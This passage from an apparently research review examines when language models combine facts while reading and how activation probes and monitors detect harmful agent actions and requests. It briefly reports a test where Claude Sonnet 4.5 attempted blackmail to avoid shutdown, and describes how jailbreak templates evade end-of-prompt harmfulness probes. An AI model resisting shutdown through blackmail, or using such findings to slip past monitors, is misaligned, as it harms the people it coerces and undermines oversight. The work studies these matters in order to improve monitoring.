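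One of their patching experiments tests whether the activation at the last token contains the answer or a pointer to it. In the original story, the first drink is beer, the second is coffee, and the correct answer is coffee. In a second story, with other drinks, the correct answer is tea, which comes first. They copied the last-token activation from the second story into the first. If that activation contained the answer, the model should output "tea". With patches between layers 34 and 52, Llama-3-70B instead output "beer", which is the answer to neither story, because the activation pointed to the first drink. The patch produced "tea" only beyond layer 56. The result held across 80 stories, and the researchers report the same mechanism in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B.

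They then added a sentence saying whether one character could see what the other was doing. If Bob can see Carla, he also knows what is in her cup. Patching this sentence alone changed the answer between layers 10 and 23, and patching only the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. Between those two ranges, the answer changed only when both were patched together. Prakash and colleagues take this to mean that the model marks the sentence while reading and looks back at it from the question to update what Bob knows. This is the closest parallel to the server example, where a remark about ownership also changes the right response to something else in the transcript.

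Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, studied what happens when two boxes exchange their contents. Box R holds a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The text then swaps the contents of R and S and asks what is in R. Suppose that each box and its object share a label k, with 0 for R, 1 for S and 2 for T. The model could relabel everything as soon as it reads the swap, or it could leave the labels alone and apply the swap when it answers:

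ρ(0) = 1, ρ(1) = 0, ρ(2) = 2

answer for box k = the object with label ρ(k)

For Box R, ρ(0) is 1, and the object with label 1 is the sock. To test whether the model updated the boxes' contents when it read the swap or worked them out when answering, the researchers patched the full stop after the swap sentence and, separately, the colon just before the answer. If the model had stored a complete updated record at the full stop, patching it should have changed the answers about all three boxes. It had only a limited effect on the answers about one box, while patching the colon had a stronger and more consistent effect on the answers about all three. The model had therefore processed the swap to some extent before the question, but it worked out the new contents mainly when answering.

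Oh and Demberg found evidence for this mechanism in four Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, though the attention heads work differently in the two families. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 heads were enough to answer 89% of the questions correctly, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size. An updated record could be stored somewhere other than the full stop, but together with the box probes, the result makes lazy retrieval the best explanation for this kind of task.

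### Models that combine changes as they go

A language model can also learn to keep a running record. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, fine-tuned models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families on sequences of actions that rearrange three or five objects. After every action the model had to output the new order. Some of the models learned to combine the actions in groups that double in size with each layer. With eight actions, the first layer combines pairs, the second combines the pairs into groups of four, and the third covers all eight. In general, the activation at position t after l layers represents the combined effect of the last 2^l actions:

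h(t, l) = a(t − 2^l + 1) · … · a(t)

A sequence of 100 actions therefore takes seven layers, since 2^7 is 128. As this method predicts, the number of positions where probes could recover the current order grew roughly exponentially from layer to layer. Other models first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then identified the correct order among the rest in a similar way.

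This is consistent with the box results. Li and colleagues trained their models to output the order after every action, so every position acts as a query. In the box task, the next sentence is usually about something else, so the model doesn't need a box's new contents right away. Tang and colleagues also point out that their texts name the objects involved, so a model can often find the answer by looking for the right word, while a model that composes rearrangements has to calculate it. Together, the experiments suggest that whether a model keeps a running record depends on what its training rewarded.

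The doubling method also shows a drawback of waiting for the question. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it may be unable to resolve a long chain of dependent changes at a single token. Written reasoning avoids this by spreading the work over many tokens. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) found that Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o stayed acceptably accurate as the number of updates grew, particularly when they wrote out their reasoning and could store intermediate results in the text. A monitor may therefore find a combined result in the reasoning that it could not have found in the original passages.

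### From boxes to the server

In the box task, the answer is always a word the model has already read, so the model can copy it later. In the server session, the model has to infer that clearing the server would destroy another company's data, because this isn't written anywhere in the session. That removes one reason to delay the work, but it isn't by itself a reason to do the work at the third message.

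Training might lead chat models to detect harm as they read. Developers train them extensively to recognise harmful requests, whereas the contents of a box are arbitrary. A chat model may well recognise a request for instructions to make a poison while it is still reading the request. It could also attach a general warning to a remark about who owns something. Tang and colleagues probed base models, which have had no training as assistants, so their results provide little evidence about either possibility. The results are more relevant to a danger that comes only from combining two ordinary facts.

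Another reason for caution is that the probed models often failed the task in the format used for probing, which had no instructions or examples. CodeLlama-13B gave the exact contents of a box in only 5.1% of texts with one relevant operation, and Llama-3.1-70B in 28.8%. Two worked examples raised Llama-3.1-70B to 91.3% on one operation and 57.3% on seven, but Tang and colleagues didn't probe it in that format. They also found signs that worked examples change how CodeLlama handles removals. A model that tracks changes more reliably might keep a better record, and current models are much more capable than either of these. However, the lookback experiments used instruction-tuned models of up to 405 billion parameters and only stories that the models answered correctly, and there were still pointers where a finished answer might have been.

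If the finding carries over, a probe at the third message could detect only who owns the server. To flag the deletion, a monitor would have to combine the owner's identity with the later request, or probe the model at a point where the model has already combined the two.

That point may come slightly later than the request. In the box task, the number in the last sentence identifies the relevant box. The local probes had a precision of 9% at that number, compared with 57% at "the", where the model has to produce the answer. In the server session, the corresponding positions are the word "server" in "now clear the server" and the end of the prompt. This suggests that the end of the prompt, or the reasoning that follows, is a better place to look for the danger than the words of the request.

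The removal tag suggests another risk. Suppose the other company owns two servers and the user says the agent no longer needs permission to change the first. If the model tags the need for permission as lifted without linking the tag to that server, it may also become less careful with the second, just as Llama-3.1-70B lost track of the second pill in 27% of texts. A probe that reads this tag would make the same mistake and classify the deletion as allowed. A developer could test for this by lifting the restriction on one server, asking the agent to clear the other, and checking both the agent's action and the probe's score.

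## What is assessed while reading, and whether the model uses it

In the box experiments, models did most of the computation only after the last sentence named a box. But a box's contents depend on several events, whereas much of what a monitor looks for is a property of a single passage, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or a claim is plausible. These properties don't depend on what is asked later. There is good evidence that models assess them while reading, but also evidence that the results often have little influence on what the models do next.

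### Judgements nobody asked for

Waldis and colleagues studied five kinds of yes-or-no judgement, with 5,000 short texts for each. Their main experiments used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They put the instruction before the text in one prompt, put it after the text in another, and replaced it with four solved examples in a third. They then tested whether linear probes could recover the correct judgement from the average activation over the text's tokens, and whether other probes could recover it from the average over the tokens of the model's answer.

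Probes on the text did about equally well with all three prompts. Their accuracy varied by at most ±0.7 percentage points, compared with ±2.2 points for probes on the answer's tokens. If the models judged grammar only on request, probes on the text should have done clearly worse when the instruction came last. An unrelated instruction, which asked how often the letter "a" occurs, lowered probe accuracy by 2 points on the text and by 10 points on the answer. This test with an unrelated instruction is close to a monitor's usual situation, because users rarely ask a model to judge the property that the monitor is looking for.

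The attention blocks gave a similar result. Hiding the instruction from the text alone lowered the models' accuracy by 4 points, and hiding the instruction from everything that followed lowered it by 58. Probe accuracy on the text fell by 0.8 points in both cases. Waldis and colleagues treat the 58 points as an upper limit, because a model that can't see the instruction may not know that it should answer yes or no. Grammar was a partial exception, because hiding the instruction from the text alone lowered the models' accuracy by 13 points. This suggests that they sometimes use an instruction while reading.

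A judgement that a probe can decode from the text is a poor guide to the model's answer. The researchers compared probe accuracy with the models' own accuracy using Kendall's τ. This statistic takes every pair of cases and subtracts the share that the two measures rank in opposite orders from the share that they rank in the same order. A case here is one combination of model, task and prompt. For probes on the answer, τ was 0.62, which means that the two measures agreed on about 81% of pairs if there were no ties. For probes on the text it was −0.15, or agreement on about 43% of pairs. For individual texts, the link between the text probes and the model's behaviour was positive but weak:

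| Judgement | A text that fails it | τ, text tokens | τ, answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | The patient care for Adam. | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Free of stereotypes | The strong mover carried the couch. | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Consistency | It was really manly, it was really unmanly. | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| World knowledge | Ali is 35 years older than Wei. Ali is Wei's child. | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Facts of a story | Carter puts the banana in the basket. It is in the cupboard. | 0.15 | 0.22 |

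In the last row, the probes on the text did comparatively well, even though objects move around in these stories. This doesn't necessarily contradict lazy retrieval, because each text ends with a claim about where the object is. That claim is itself a query, so it could prompt the model to compute the object's location before the text ends.

Larger models encoded more about the judgement. Between the smallest and largest Qwen models, with 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, the information that probes recovered grew by 30% on the text and 46% on the answer. Instruction tuning, which turns a base model into an assistant, barely changed the information in the text's tokens but added a good deal to the answer's. Waldis and colleagues conclude that scale and tuning mostly improve how a model expresses what it has already encoded. They tested only one-word answers, so the results might differ for a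 long reply or an agent's plan. Stable accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a single probe with a single threshold would work across prompts, as a deployed monitor would need.

### Reactions to a message

Noticing danger is a more useful example for monitoring than noticing bad grammar. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for such reactions in Anthropic's Claude models. They used a tool that they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer l, they measured how a small change in an activation there alters the final activations at the same position t and at later positions t′, then averaged the results over 1,000 texts:

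J_l = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t), over texts and over positions with t′ ≥ t

words(l, t) = softmax( W · norm( J_l · h(l, t) ) )

W is the matrix the model uses to turn a final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and norm rescales the vector first. The output is a ranked list of the words that this activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, now or later. Unlike a probe, the lens needs no labelled examples, but it can show only concepts with a single-token name.

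In one test, a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they took Tylenol, a painkiller, and that the pain is now gone. At the word "is" in the remark about the pain, the lens's top words included "safe" and "maximum" when the dose was 1,000 mg, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" when it was 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose. The model had therefore connected the drug with the dose and assessed the result before the user made any request. In the base model, the top words at the same position were "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

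Other examples follow the same pattern. In nine messages that mentioned a bereavement in passing, both the trained assistant and the base model expressed sympathy in their replies, but words of sympathy ranked higher in the trained assistant while each model was still reading the message. In another transcript, an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results. At a position inside those results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", and the model's reply ignored the results without explaining why. The prompt sets are small, some of them single cases, and for the bereavement messages the researchers chose in advance which words to look for.

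The contrast with the base model may not conflict with the finding that instruction tuning barely changes the text's tokens, because the methods measure different things. A linear probe can succeed with any consistent trace of a property, while the lens shows only what the model is ready to put into words. Training might make some of the information easier to put into words without changing how much there is. The kind of judgement may also matter, since noticing an overdose is more relevant to an assistant's training than noticing a grammatical error.

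Gurnee and colleagues also found that a question placed before a passage changes what the lens shows on it. When they asked the model to predict the passage's next word, it correctly gave an adjective, but "adjective" was not among the lens's top words at any token. When they asked what part of speech the next word would be, "adjective" appeared at three tokens of the same passage. The model must have used the next word's part of speech both times. The question seems to have changed how the model represented it, so a probe and the lens could give different results on whether an instruction affects reading.

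### Interpretations that arrive too late

A model can also interpret a passage correctly and still answer as if it hadn't. Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, give the example of John, who goes fishing and walks to the bank. A model may say yes when asked whether John can make an ATM transaction there. To answer correctly, it has to use "fishing" to interpret "bank" as a riverbank, and the question's tokens have to read that interpretation from "bank". Both processes run through the same layers, so if the question's tokens read "bank" at layer 10 and the model settles the word's meaning only at layer 25, they read an unfinished interpretation. The paper calls this a race condition, a term from computing for a fault in which parallel processes finish in the wrong order.

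The main experiments tested Gemma-2-9B on ambiguous words, facts that the prompt had changed (such as a country's capital), and the gender of people in various professions. Adding up to five irrelevant sentences sharply reduced accuracy in all three cases, even though the longest prompts were only about 100 to 200 tokens long. The researchers then blocked attention to the sentence containing the clue, five layers at a time. This lowered accuracy in the early layers but had no effect beyond about the middle of the network. The model's eventual answer also became visible at the last token of the prompt around layer 20, roughly halfway through the network.

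To test whether the model formed the correct interpretation too late, Lepori and colleagues copied the activation at the ambiguous word from an upper layer into a lower layer of the same run. This raised accuracy, and by a similar amount when they held the copied activation fixed through the layers in between, so the gain came from having the interpretation earlier and not from extra processing. Random changes to the activation helped far less. The researchers counted a success if any combination of layers worked, so the gains show the effect of the best patch for each case rather than of one fixed patch. In other failures, the model seems not to have reached the right interpretation at any layer.

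A probe in a high layer can therefore recover an interpretation that came too late to affect the answer. Suppose the user in the server session had written "that one isn't ours", and the model worked out at layer 50 which machine "that one" meant. If the model drew on this remark mainly around layer 30 when processing the later request, a probe at layer 50 would correctly show that another company owns the server, but the agent might still clear the server. The experiments used small models from 2023 and 2024, and current ones probably make fewer errors with ambiguous words, but the constraint comes from the architecture, so it still applies to them.

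### Information the model does not use

Information is decodable if a probe can recover it from an activation, and used if removing or altering it changes what the model does. The rhyming experiments showed that information can be decodable without being used, since the coming rhyme was decodable at the line break in two of the three models that did not rely on it there. Plain facts about people and objects can also be decodable but unused.

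Such facts are easy to decode from a model's activations. Propositional probes (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) recover simple statements that link an entity with a property. A monitor for the server session could use such probes to keep its own list of who owns what, and check each request against it. Earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt suggests that when a model reads "Alice prepares food", it stores the link by adding a vector formed at "Alice" to the activation at "food". The model can later use that vector to find "food".

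In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) tested whether a single token can carry facts about more than one entity. They wrote 10,000 prompts, each describing eight fictional characters in four sentences each. Each description implied one of 15 traits without having to name it. For example, one character watches raindrops on windowpanes and collects smooth stones. They took activations at the full stops in these descriptions, from layer 45 of 64 in Qwen3-32B, and trained a probe to predict, at each one, the trait of every character described so far.

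An ordinary linear probe would assume that the model encodes "patient" in the same direction whether the patient character is the current one or an earlier one. This probe instead had four linear classifiers, or slots, and a separate router for each character that decided how much weight to give each slot. For character e at position t, its prediction is

p(e, t) = softmax( α₁W₁h(t) + α₂W₂h(t) + α₃W₃h(t) + α₄W₄h(t) )

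Each W is one slot's weights, and the α's are the router's weights for that character and position, which add up to one. Training did not assign the slots roles, but one learned to read the trait of the character being described (the paper calls it the current-entity slot), and another learned to read the trait of the character described just before (the prior-entity slot). The two slots' weights were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.11), so the model encodes the same trait in different directions depending on whether it belongs to the current character or the previous one.

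Averaged over all characters and positions, accuracy was 29.7% with one slot, 47.0% with two and 56.3% with four, compared with 6.7% for guessing. The probe identified the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait well, but did much worse on earlier characters, except the first in the list. The result for the current character suggests that the model infers traits while reading, since no one had asked about them. The probe may rely partly on familiar wording if the same descriptions recur across prompts.

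The researchers then tested what the model does with the copy of the previous character's trait, using short lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool. Carol is funny." In this example, Bob's tokens carry a copy of "Alice" and "tall". The tests altered that copy and left Alice's own tokens alone:

| Task | Effect of altering the copy on Bob's tokens |
|---|---|
| Say who came after Alice | Shifts the answer |
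| Say whether any neighbours have opposite traits | Makes "yes" more or less likely, as intended |
| Say whether anyone is tall | Almost none |
| Name the tall character | None |
| Recite the list | None |

Changing Alice's own tokens did change the answers about who is tall. The model therefore uses the copy to relate neighbours to each other, but reads the original tokens to answer a question about one person. Bogdan and Lindsey compare this with blindsight, in which people react to things they can't report seeing. A simpler explanation is that the model can answer such questions without the copy, by attending directly to Alice's tokens.

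The copies could make a probe's results misleading in two ways. A probe might fire on a harmless message because its activations carry traces of the previous message, so the alarm would point to the wrong message. The probe might also detect who owns the server in the activations of the message after the one that mentioned it, and a developer might conclude that the model is still using the fact. But in these experiments, a fact could be present in a later activation without affecting the model's answer to a direct question about it.

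### The same information in different tasks

Whether a model uses a piece of information depends partly on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish followed by various requests, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often for all of them. They then swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" on the tokens of the request. After the swap, the model named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to, and it still noticed when the passage contained a French sentence. The pattern held across eight passages.

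The model clearly used other information about the language to write in Spanish. The directions the lens shows seem to matter when the model has to report something or apply it in a new way, and less for routine work such as continuing a text. So an activation that influences one task may not influence another. To find out whether an agent relies on a warning about the server, a developer has to test the agent's decision to clear the server as well as its answer when asked who owns it.

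Even within a single task, most of what a probe reads may be unused. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with questions that require an unstated step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. They built a probe for the missing concept (here "spider") by averaging activations over prompts that implied it. They then split the probe's direction into two parts, a combination of a few lens directions and the remainder. The lens part typically explained 10 to 15% of the probe's variance, yet swapping it for the corresponding part of another concept changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers prevented the lens part from changing as a result.

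A probe trained on labels uses whichever directions best separate the training examples, and these could lie mostly outside the part that drives the answer. Such a probe can still be a good detector, but in unusual sessions it has the same weakness as a probe for the unused rhyme.

In another of the paper's examples, a representation clearly affects the model's behaviour. The test has an assistant learn from a company's emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 read about the affair, the lens showed "leverage" and "scandal"; early in the prompt it also showed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and related words, the model said it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. Recognising the test had therefore prevented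 some of the attempts, though in most runs the model still refused on ethical grounds. Because the model recognised the scenario, "leverage" may partly reflect familiarity with this kind of story rather than an assessment made from the emails alone.

### Two facts on one token

Some sentences force a model to connect two facts at the same word. Bogdan and Lindsey used pairs such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Here "food" comes after both of its verbs, so the model has to link it with Alice preparing and with Bob consuming. They then had the model complete a sentence about one of the four combinations, in 400 prompts.

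Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance, and larger open models such as Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B were often wrong. A score of up to 75% isn't evidence of success, because a model that stores one link per word and guesses the other gets half the questions right for certain and half of the rest by luck (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", which lets the model store each link at a different name.

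Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were the most consistently correct on the difficult version. Stronger models have since replaced both, so the ability is probably common among leading models. How they do it is unknown. They might store each pair of person and verb as a single vector, keep the pairs in separate slots, or put one link on "food" and the other on the full stop. The experiments on what the model uses all involved Qwen3-32B, which can't do the task, so the newest models may make more use of facts they carry forward. A model that writes out its reasoning could also restate the facts in separate sentences.

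### How this fits with lazy retrieval

These findings are compatible with the box experiments if models assess a property of one passage while reading it, but work out a state that depends on several separate events only when it is needed. This is an inference from experiments on different models and tasks, none of which tested it directly.

There are reasons to expect a model to assess the current passage as it reads, but not to combine distant facts in advance. A property of the current passage, such as its tone or the meaning of an ambiguous word, usually helps to predict the next words, and experiments on planning suggest that most apparent foresight is a by-product of such predictions. Combinations of distant facts rarely help in this way, and there are too many to prepare. A session with 300 facts has 44,850 pairs, almost none of which will matter. The model also seems to hold only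 a little information ready at once. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far appeared in the lens at any one position. Attention can still retrieve the others from the cache, so this limits what the model holds ready at a token, not what it can look up.

Another result from Gurnee and colleagues supports a division between simple judgements and combined ones. They removed the ten strongest lens directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to produce. The model judged sentiment and grammar almost as well as before, but its accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell nearly to zero when they removed the directions over a wide range of layers. The two kinds of judgement therefore rely on different parts of the activations, though this doesn't establish when each happens.

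The distance between facts, their usefulness for understanding the next words and an earlier query could all affect whether a model combines the facts while reading. The number of facts can't be the only factor, since recognising the overdose requires both a drug and a dose, and recognising the riverbank requires both a fishing trip and a bank. In both cases the facts are close together and combining them helps make sense of the next few words. The model in the slot experiments also compared neighbouring characters while reading, but there the question about opposite traits came before the list. No one has shown that it would make the comparison without being asked.

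A direct test could extend the earlier example of the archive on a machine named Ada by adding a second machine, Boole. One message says which machine holds the archive and which holds the mail. A later message says which machine belongs to the firm and which belongs to another company. Both messages name both machines, so a repeated name doesn't reveal who owns the machine with the archive. At the end, the user asks the agent to delete the archive.

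| The archive is on | The other company owns | Deleting the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | Ada | Harms the other company |
| Ada | Boole | Harmless |
| Boole | Ada | Harmless |
| Boole | Boole | Harms the other company |

This design prevents a linear probe from succeeding by adding up two separate facts. Let a = 1 if the archive is on Ada and b = 1 if the other company owns Ada; each is 0 otherwise. A probe that uses only these facts gives the score αa + βb, up to a constant. The harmful sessions then score α + β and 0, and the harmless ones score α and β. Of the four comparisons between a harmful and a harmless session, two depend only on the sign of α and two only on the sign of β. In each pair, the harmful session scores higher once and lower once, or ties both times if the weight is zero. The AUROC is therefore 0.5 for any weights, and a linear probe can do better only if the activation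 represents the combination of the two facts.

If the inference is right, a probe at the end of the second message should score close to 0.5 when many messages separate it from the first, and the same kind of probe should do well at the end of the prompt. In sessions that give both facts in one sentence, such as "Ada, where the archive is, belongs to another company", a probe should succeed by the end of that sentence. Moving the two messages closer together would show whether distance matters. Telling the agent at the start to watch for other people's data would show whether an earlier query makes the model combine the facts as it reads. If the probe succeeded at the second message without that warning, and patching that message's activations changed how careful the agent was, the inference would be wrong for that model. A monitor could then flag the session before the user asked for anything.

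## Detecting harmful requests: at the passage, at the end of the prompt or in the reply

Harmful requests are simpler than the server session because the danger usually lies in a single message. The overdose example also suggests that a chat model can react to danger while it is still reading. Many monitors nevertheless read only the end-of-prompt position, not the tokens of the request.

### Why monitors read the end of the prompt

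Probing the last token of the prompt is practical because the activation there can draw on the whole prompt, gives one score per request without pooling, and is available before the model starts to reply. It is also the conventional place to take activations from, according to *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, built a monitor called SafeSwitch that can work this way. One small neural network estimates whether the request is harmful, and another estimates whether the model will comply:

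p(harmful reply) = p(harmful request) × p(compliance)

If the two estimates are 0.95 and 0.10, the product is 0.095 and SafeSwitch leaves the reply alone. If the product exceeds 0.5, it adjusts the model's output layer to favour a refusal. Reading the last token of the prompt in the last few layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the combined probe had an F1 score above 85%. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.)

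Using a monitor like this assumes that the model has gathered its assessment of the request at the end of the prompt, and that this assessment is represented in much the same way however the user words the request. The box experiments give some support to the first assumption, since those models combined facts at the position where they had to produce an answer. But the computation at the end of the prompt has to produce the start of a reply, and whether to refuse is a different question from whether the request is harmful.

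*LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* tested whether models represent a request's harmfulness separately from their decision to refuse it. The researchers compared activations at the end of the prompt with those at the last token of the user's instruction, a few formatting tokens earlier. Activations at both positions can draw on the entire instruction. At the end of the prompt, they clustered by what the model was about to do, so harmful instructions that it went on to accept were grouped with harmless ones. They clustered by harmfulness only at the instruction's last token. The researchers then took a harmless instruction and added a question about whether it could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction to the model's activations switched its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

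This result is worrying for end-of-prompt probes, because a probe that partly reads the decision to refuse will do worst on the harmful requests that the model is about to answer, and a monitor most needs to catch those. But the refusal decision can't account for everything these probes detect. In Han and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 58% of the harmful requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, yet a SafeSwitch probe at the end of the prompt caught 95% of the benchmark's held-out requests. The clusters show what varies most at a position, but a trained probe can also detect weaker signals.

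### The same requests in disguise

That 95% comes from *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026), which tests how probes handle changes in wording. Doda used the published SafeSwitch probe for Llama-3.1-8B and trained similar ones for Mistral-7B and OLMo3-7B. All were trained on plain harmful and harmless prompts, read only a prompt's last token, and flagged the prompt at a score of 0.5. Doda then made 900 disguised prompts by wrapping held-out SORRY-Bench requests in published jailbreak templates, which surround a request with role play or other misleading framing. To measure false alarms, Doda used XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

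| Share flagged at the end of the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| The same requests in disguise | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest questions | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The probes caught between 96.2% and 100% of the plain harmful requests in two other collections, so unfamiliarity does not explain why they miss disguised ones. Lowering the threshold would catch more disguised requests but would also raise a false-positive rate that is already high. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports the same weakness in other probes for harmful requests, which flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful. It also reports that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another.

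Doda also checked whether the probes were too small. Each probe first compresses the activation to 64 numbers. Increasing this to 1,024 raised detection of disguised requests from 72.2% to 78.0% on Llama, barely changed it on Mistral, and lowered it from 63.6% to 55.7% on OLMo3. These mixed results make sense because the wider probes were trained on the same plain requests, with no disguised examples to learn from.

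### What the probe finds at earlier tokens

The probes missed 696 disguised requests across the three models. Doda searched each of these prompts for the original wording of the request and found it in 279. In all 279, the probe scored above the threshold somewhere within the request but below it at the end of the prompt. On Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998, compared with 0.174 at the last token. Doda concludes that the probe can detect evidence of harm earlier in the prompt but no longer can at the end.

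A possible remedy is to run the probe on every token and take the highest score, but this flagged 100% of the harmless XSTest questions as well as 100% of the disguised requests on all three models. On Llama, the highest score averaged 0.998 for both the XSTest questions and the disguised requests. For production monitoring, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) smooths scores over consecutive tokens because a single spurious score could otherwise flag a whole sequence.

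The XSTest result also weakens the inference from the 279 cases. Doda trained the probes only on the last token, so nothing in training kept their scores low on other tokens. If such a probe fired on 5% of harmless tokens, independently for each token, it would fire at least once in 64% of harmless 20-token passages (1 − 0.95^20). Even if it fired in every harmful request, it would be only about 1.6 times as likely to fire there as in a harmless passage of the same length. If it also fired in every harmless passage, its firing would not be evidence that a request is harmful.

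Doda's only control for this comparison is 100 plain harmful prompts per model. On these, the score was high within the request and usually still high at the last token, where the probes caught 90% to 100% of them. This shows that the drop at the end is specific to the missed disguised prompts, but not that the high score within the request has anything to do with harm. To test that, Doda would have needed the highest score in harmless stretches of the same prompts, matched for length, and the scores of harmless requests in the same templates. If the probe also fired on these, the 279 cases would be no evidence of when the model recognises a harmful request.

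The located cases are also a selected group. They are the 40% of misses in which the request's original wording survived, and a probe trained on plain requests is most likely to work on these. Doda could not match the wording in the other 417 misses, so there is no evidence about how the probe would perform at the request in those prompts. If a disguise changes the words themselves, the model may have to infer what the user is asking, and this could happen well after the request.

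### Following the whole message

Since single high scores mean little, Doda turned to the sequence of activations over the user's message. The method has five steps:

1. Run the model on equal numbers of plain harmful and plain harmless prompts, and save the activation at every token.
2. Reduce each activation to 64 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which activations vary most.
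3. Fit a hidden Markov model to the harmful prompts and another to the harmless ones. Each assumes that every token is in one of two unobserved states. A state has its own typical activation and spread, and there is a fixed probability of moving from one state to the other at the next token.
4. For a new message of T tokens, calculate how probable its sequence of activations z is under each model, and compare the two.
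5. Flag the message if the result exceeds a threshold, chosen to give the best accuracy on the plain training prompts.

The comparison in the fourth step is

s = (1/T) × [ log p_harmful(z) − log p_harmless(z) ]

For a message of 40 tokens with log-probabilities of −3,000 and −3,020, s is 20/40, or 0.5. Dividing by T keeps long messages from scoring high merely because they are long.

| Trajectory model | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
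|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised requests flagged | 98.1% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| End-of-prompt misses recovered | 236 of 250 | 106 of 118 | 310 of 328 |
| Harmless XSTest questions flagged | 9.5% | 15.0% | 6.0% |

The trajectory model recovered 94% of the misses and raised fewer than half as many false alarms as the end-of-prompt probe, even though its training data included no disguised prompts. Doda still presents it as a diagnostic tool, not as a monitor to deploy.

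Every disguised prompt in the test was harmful, and none of the harmless prompts had a disguise. The trajectory model may therefore be responding to the templates, which could resemble the harmful training prompts more than the harmless ones for reasons unrelated to the request inside. It may also be responding to length. Doda found only weak to moderate correlations between length and score within each set of prompts (−0.03 to 0.48), but these don't show how much a difference in length between the sets contributes. Running the model on harmless requests in the same templates would show whether it is responding to the harm or to these other features. A detector of jailbreak templates could still be useful, since few people use them innocently, but its success would not show that the language model had recognised the harm while reading.

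### Lost, or only moved?

Even if the model recognised the harm at the request, the low score at the end of the prompt could mean either that the evidence is absent from that activation or that it is there in directions the probe doesn't read.

Doda's geometric analysis bears on this. A probe that compresses an activation to 64 numbers responds only to the part of it that lies in a space of at most 64 dimensions. For any direction d, the visible share is

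E(d) = ‖projection of d onto the probe's space‖² / ‖d‖²

The visible share of the average difference between plain harmful and plain harmless prompts was 9.0% to 12.6% in the three models. For the difference between missed disguised prompts and plain harmless ones, it was only 2.4% to 3.5%. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, a random direction would have a visible share of about 1.6% (64/4,096). The probe therefore picks up very little of whatever sets the missed prompts apart. The trajectory model's space also has 64 dimensions, but it contains 11.5% to 33.7% of the same difference.

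So the activations at the end of the missed prompts do differ from those at the end of harmless ones, mostly in ways the probe can't detect. But that difference includes all the effects of the templates, such as their length and style, and may have nothing to do with harm. Doda also found that, within the probe's space, the difference between caught and missed prompts points largely the same way as the difference between plain harmful and harmless ones. That is close to true by definition, because the probe's own score determines which prompts count as caught.

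Some evidence suggests that a probe can do much better when its training data include disguised requests. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), probes on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B reached an F1 score of 99% on WildJailbreak, a benchmark that contains such requests. However, these probes have 12.6 million parameters, enough to compute part of the answer themselves rather than read it from the model's activations, and their high score may partly reflect the benchmark's style.

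A better test would put harmful and harmless requests into the same templates, train one linear probe at the last token of the request and another at the end of the prompt, and evaluate both probes on templates not used in training.

| Request probe works | End-of-prompt probe works | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The evidence had only moved, and Doda's probes read the wrong directions |
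| Yes | No | The evidence is not available in linear form at the end |
| No | Yes | The model assesses the request at the end |
| No | No | Any recognition comes in the reply |

Even if the end-of-prompt activation lacked some evidence, the model could still access that evidence while replying, because every token of the reply can attend to the request itself.

### Recognition in the reply

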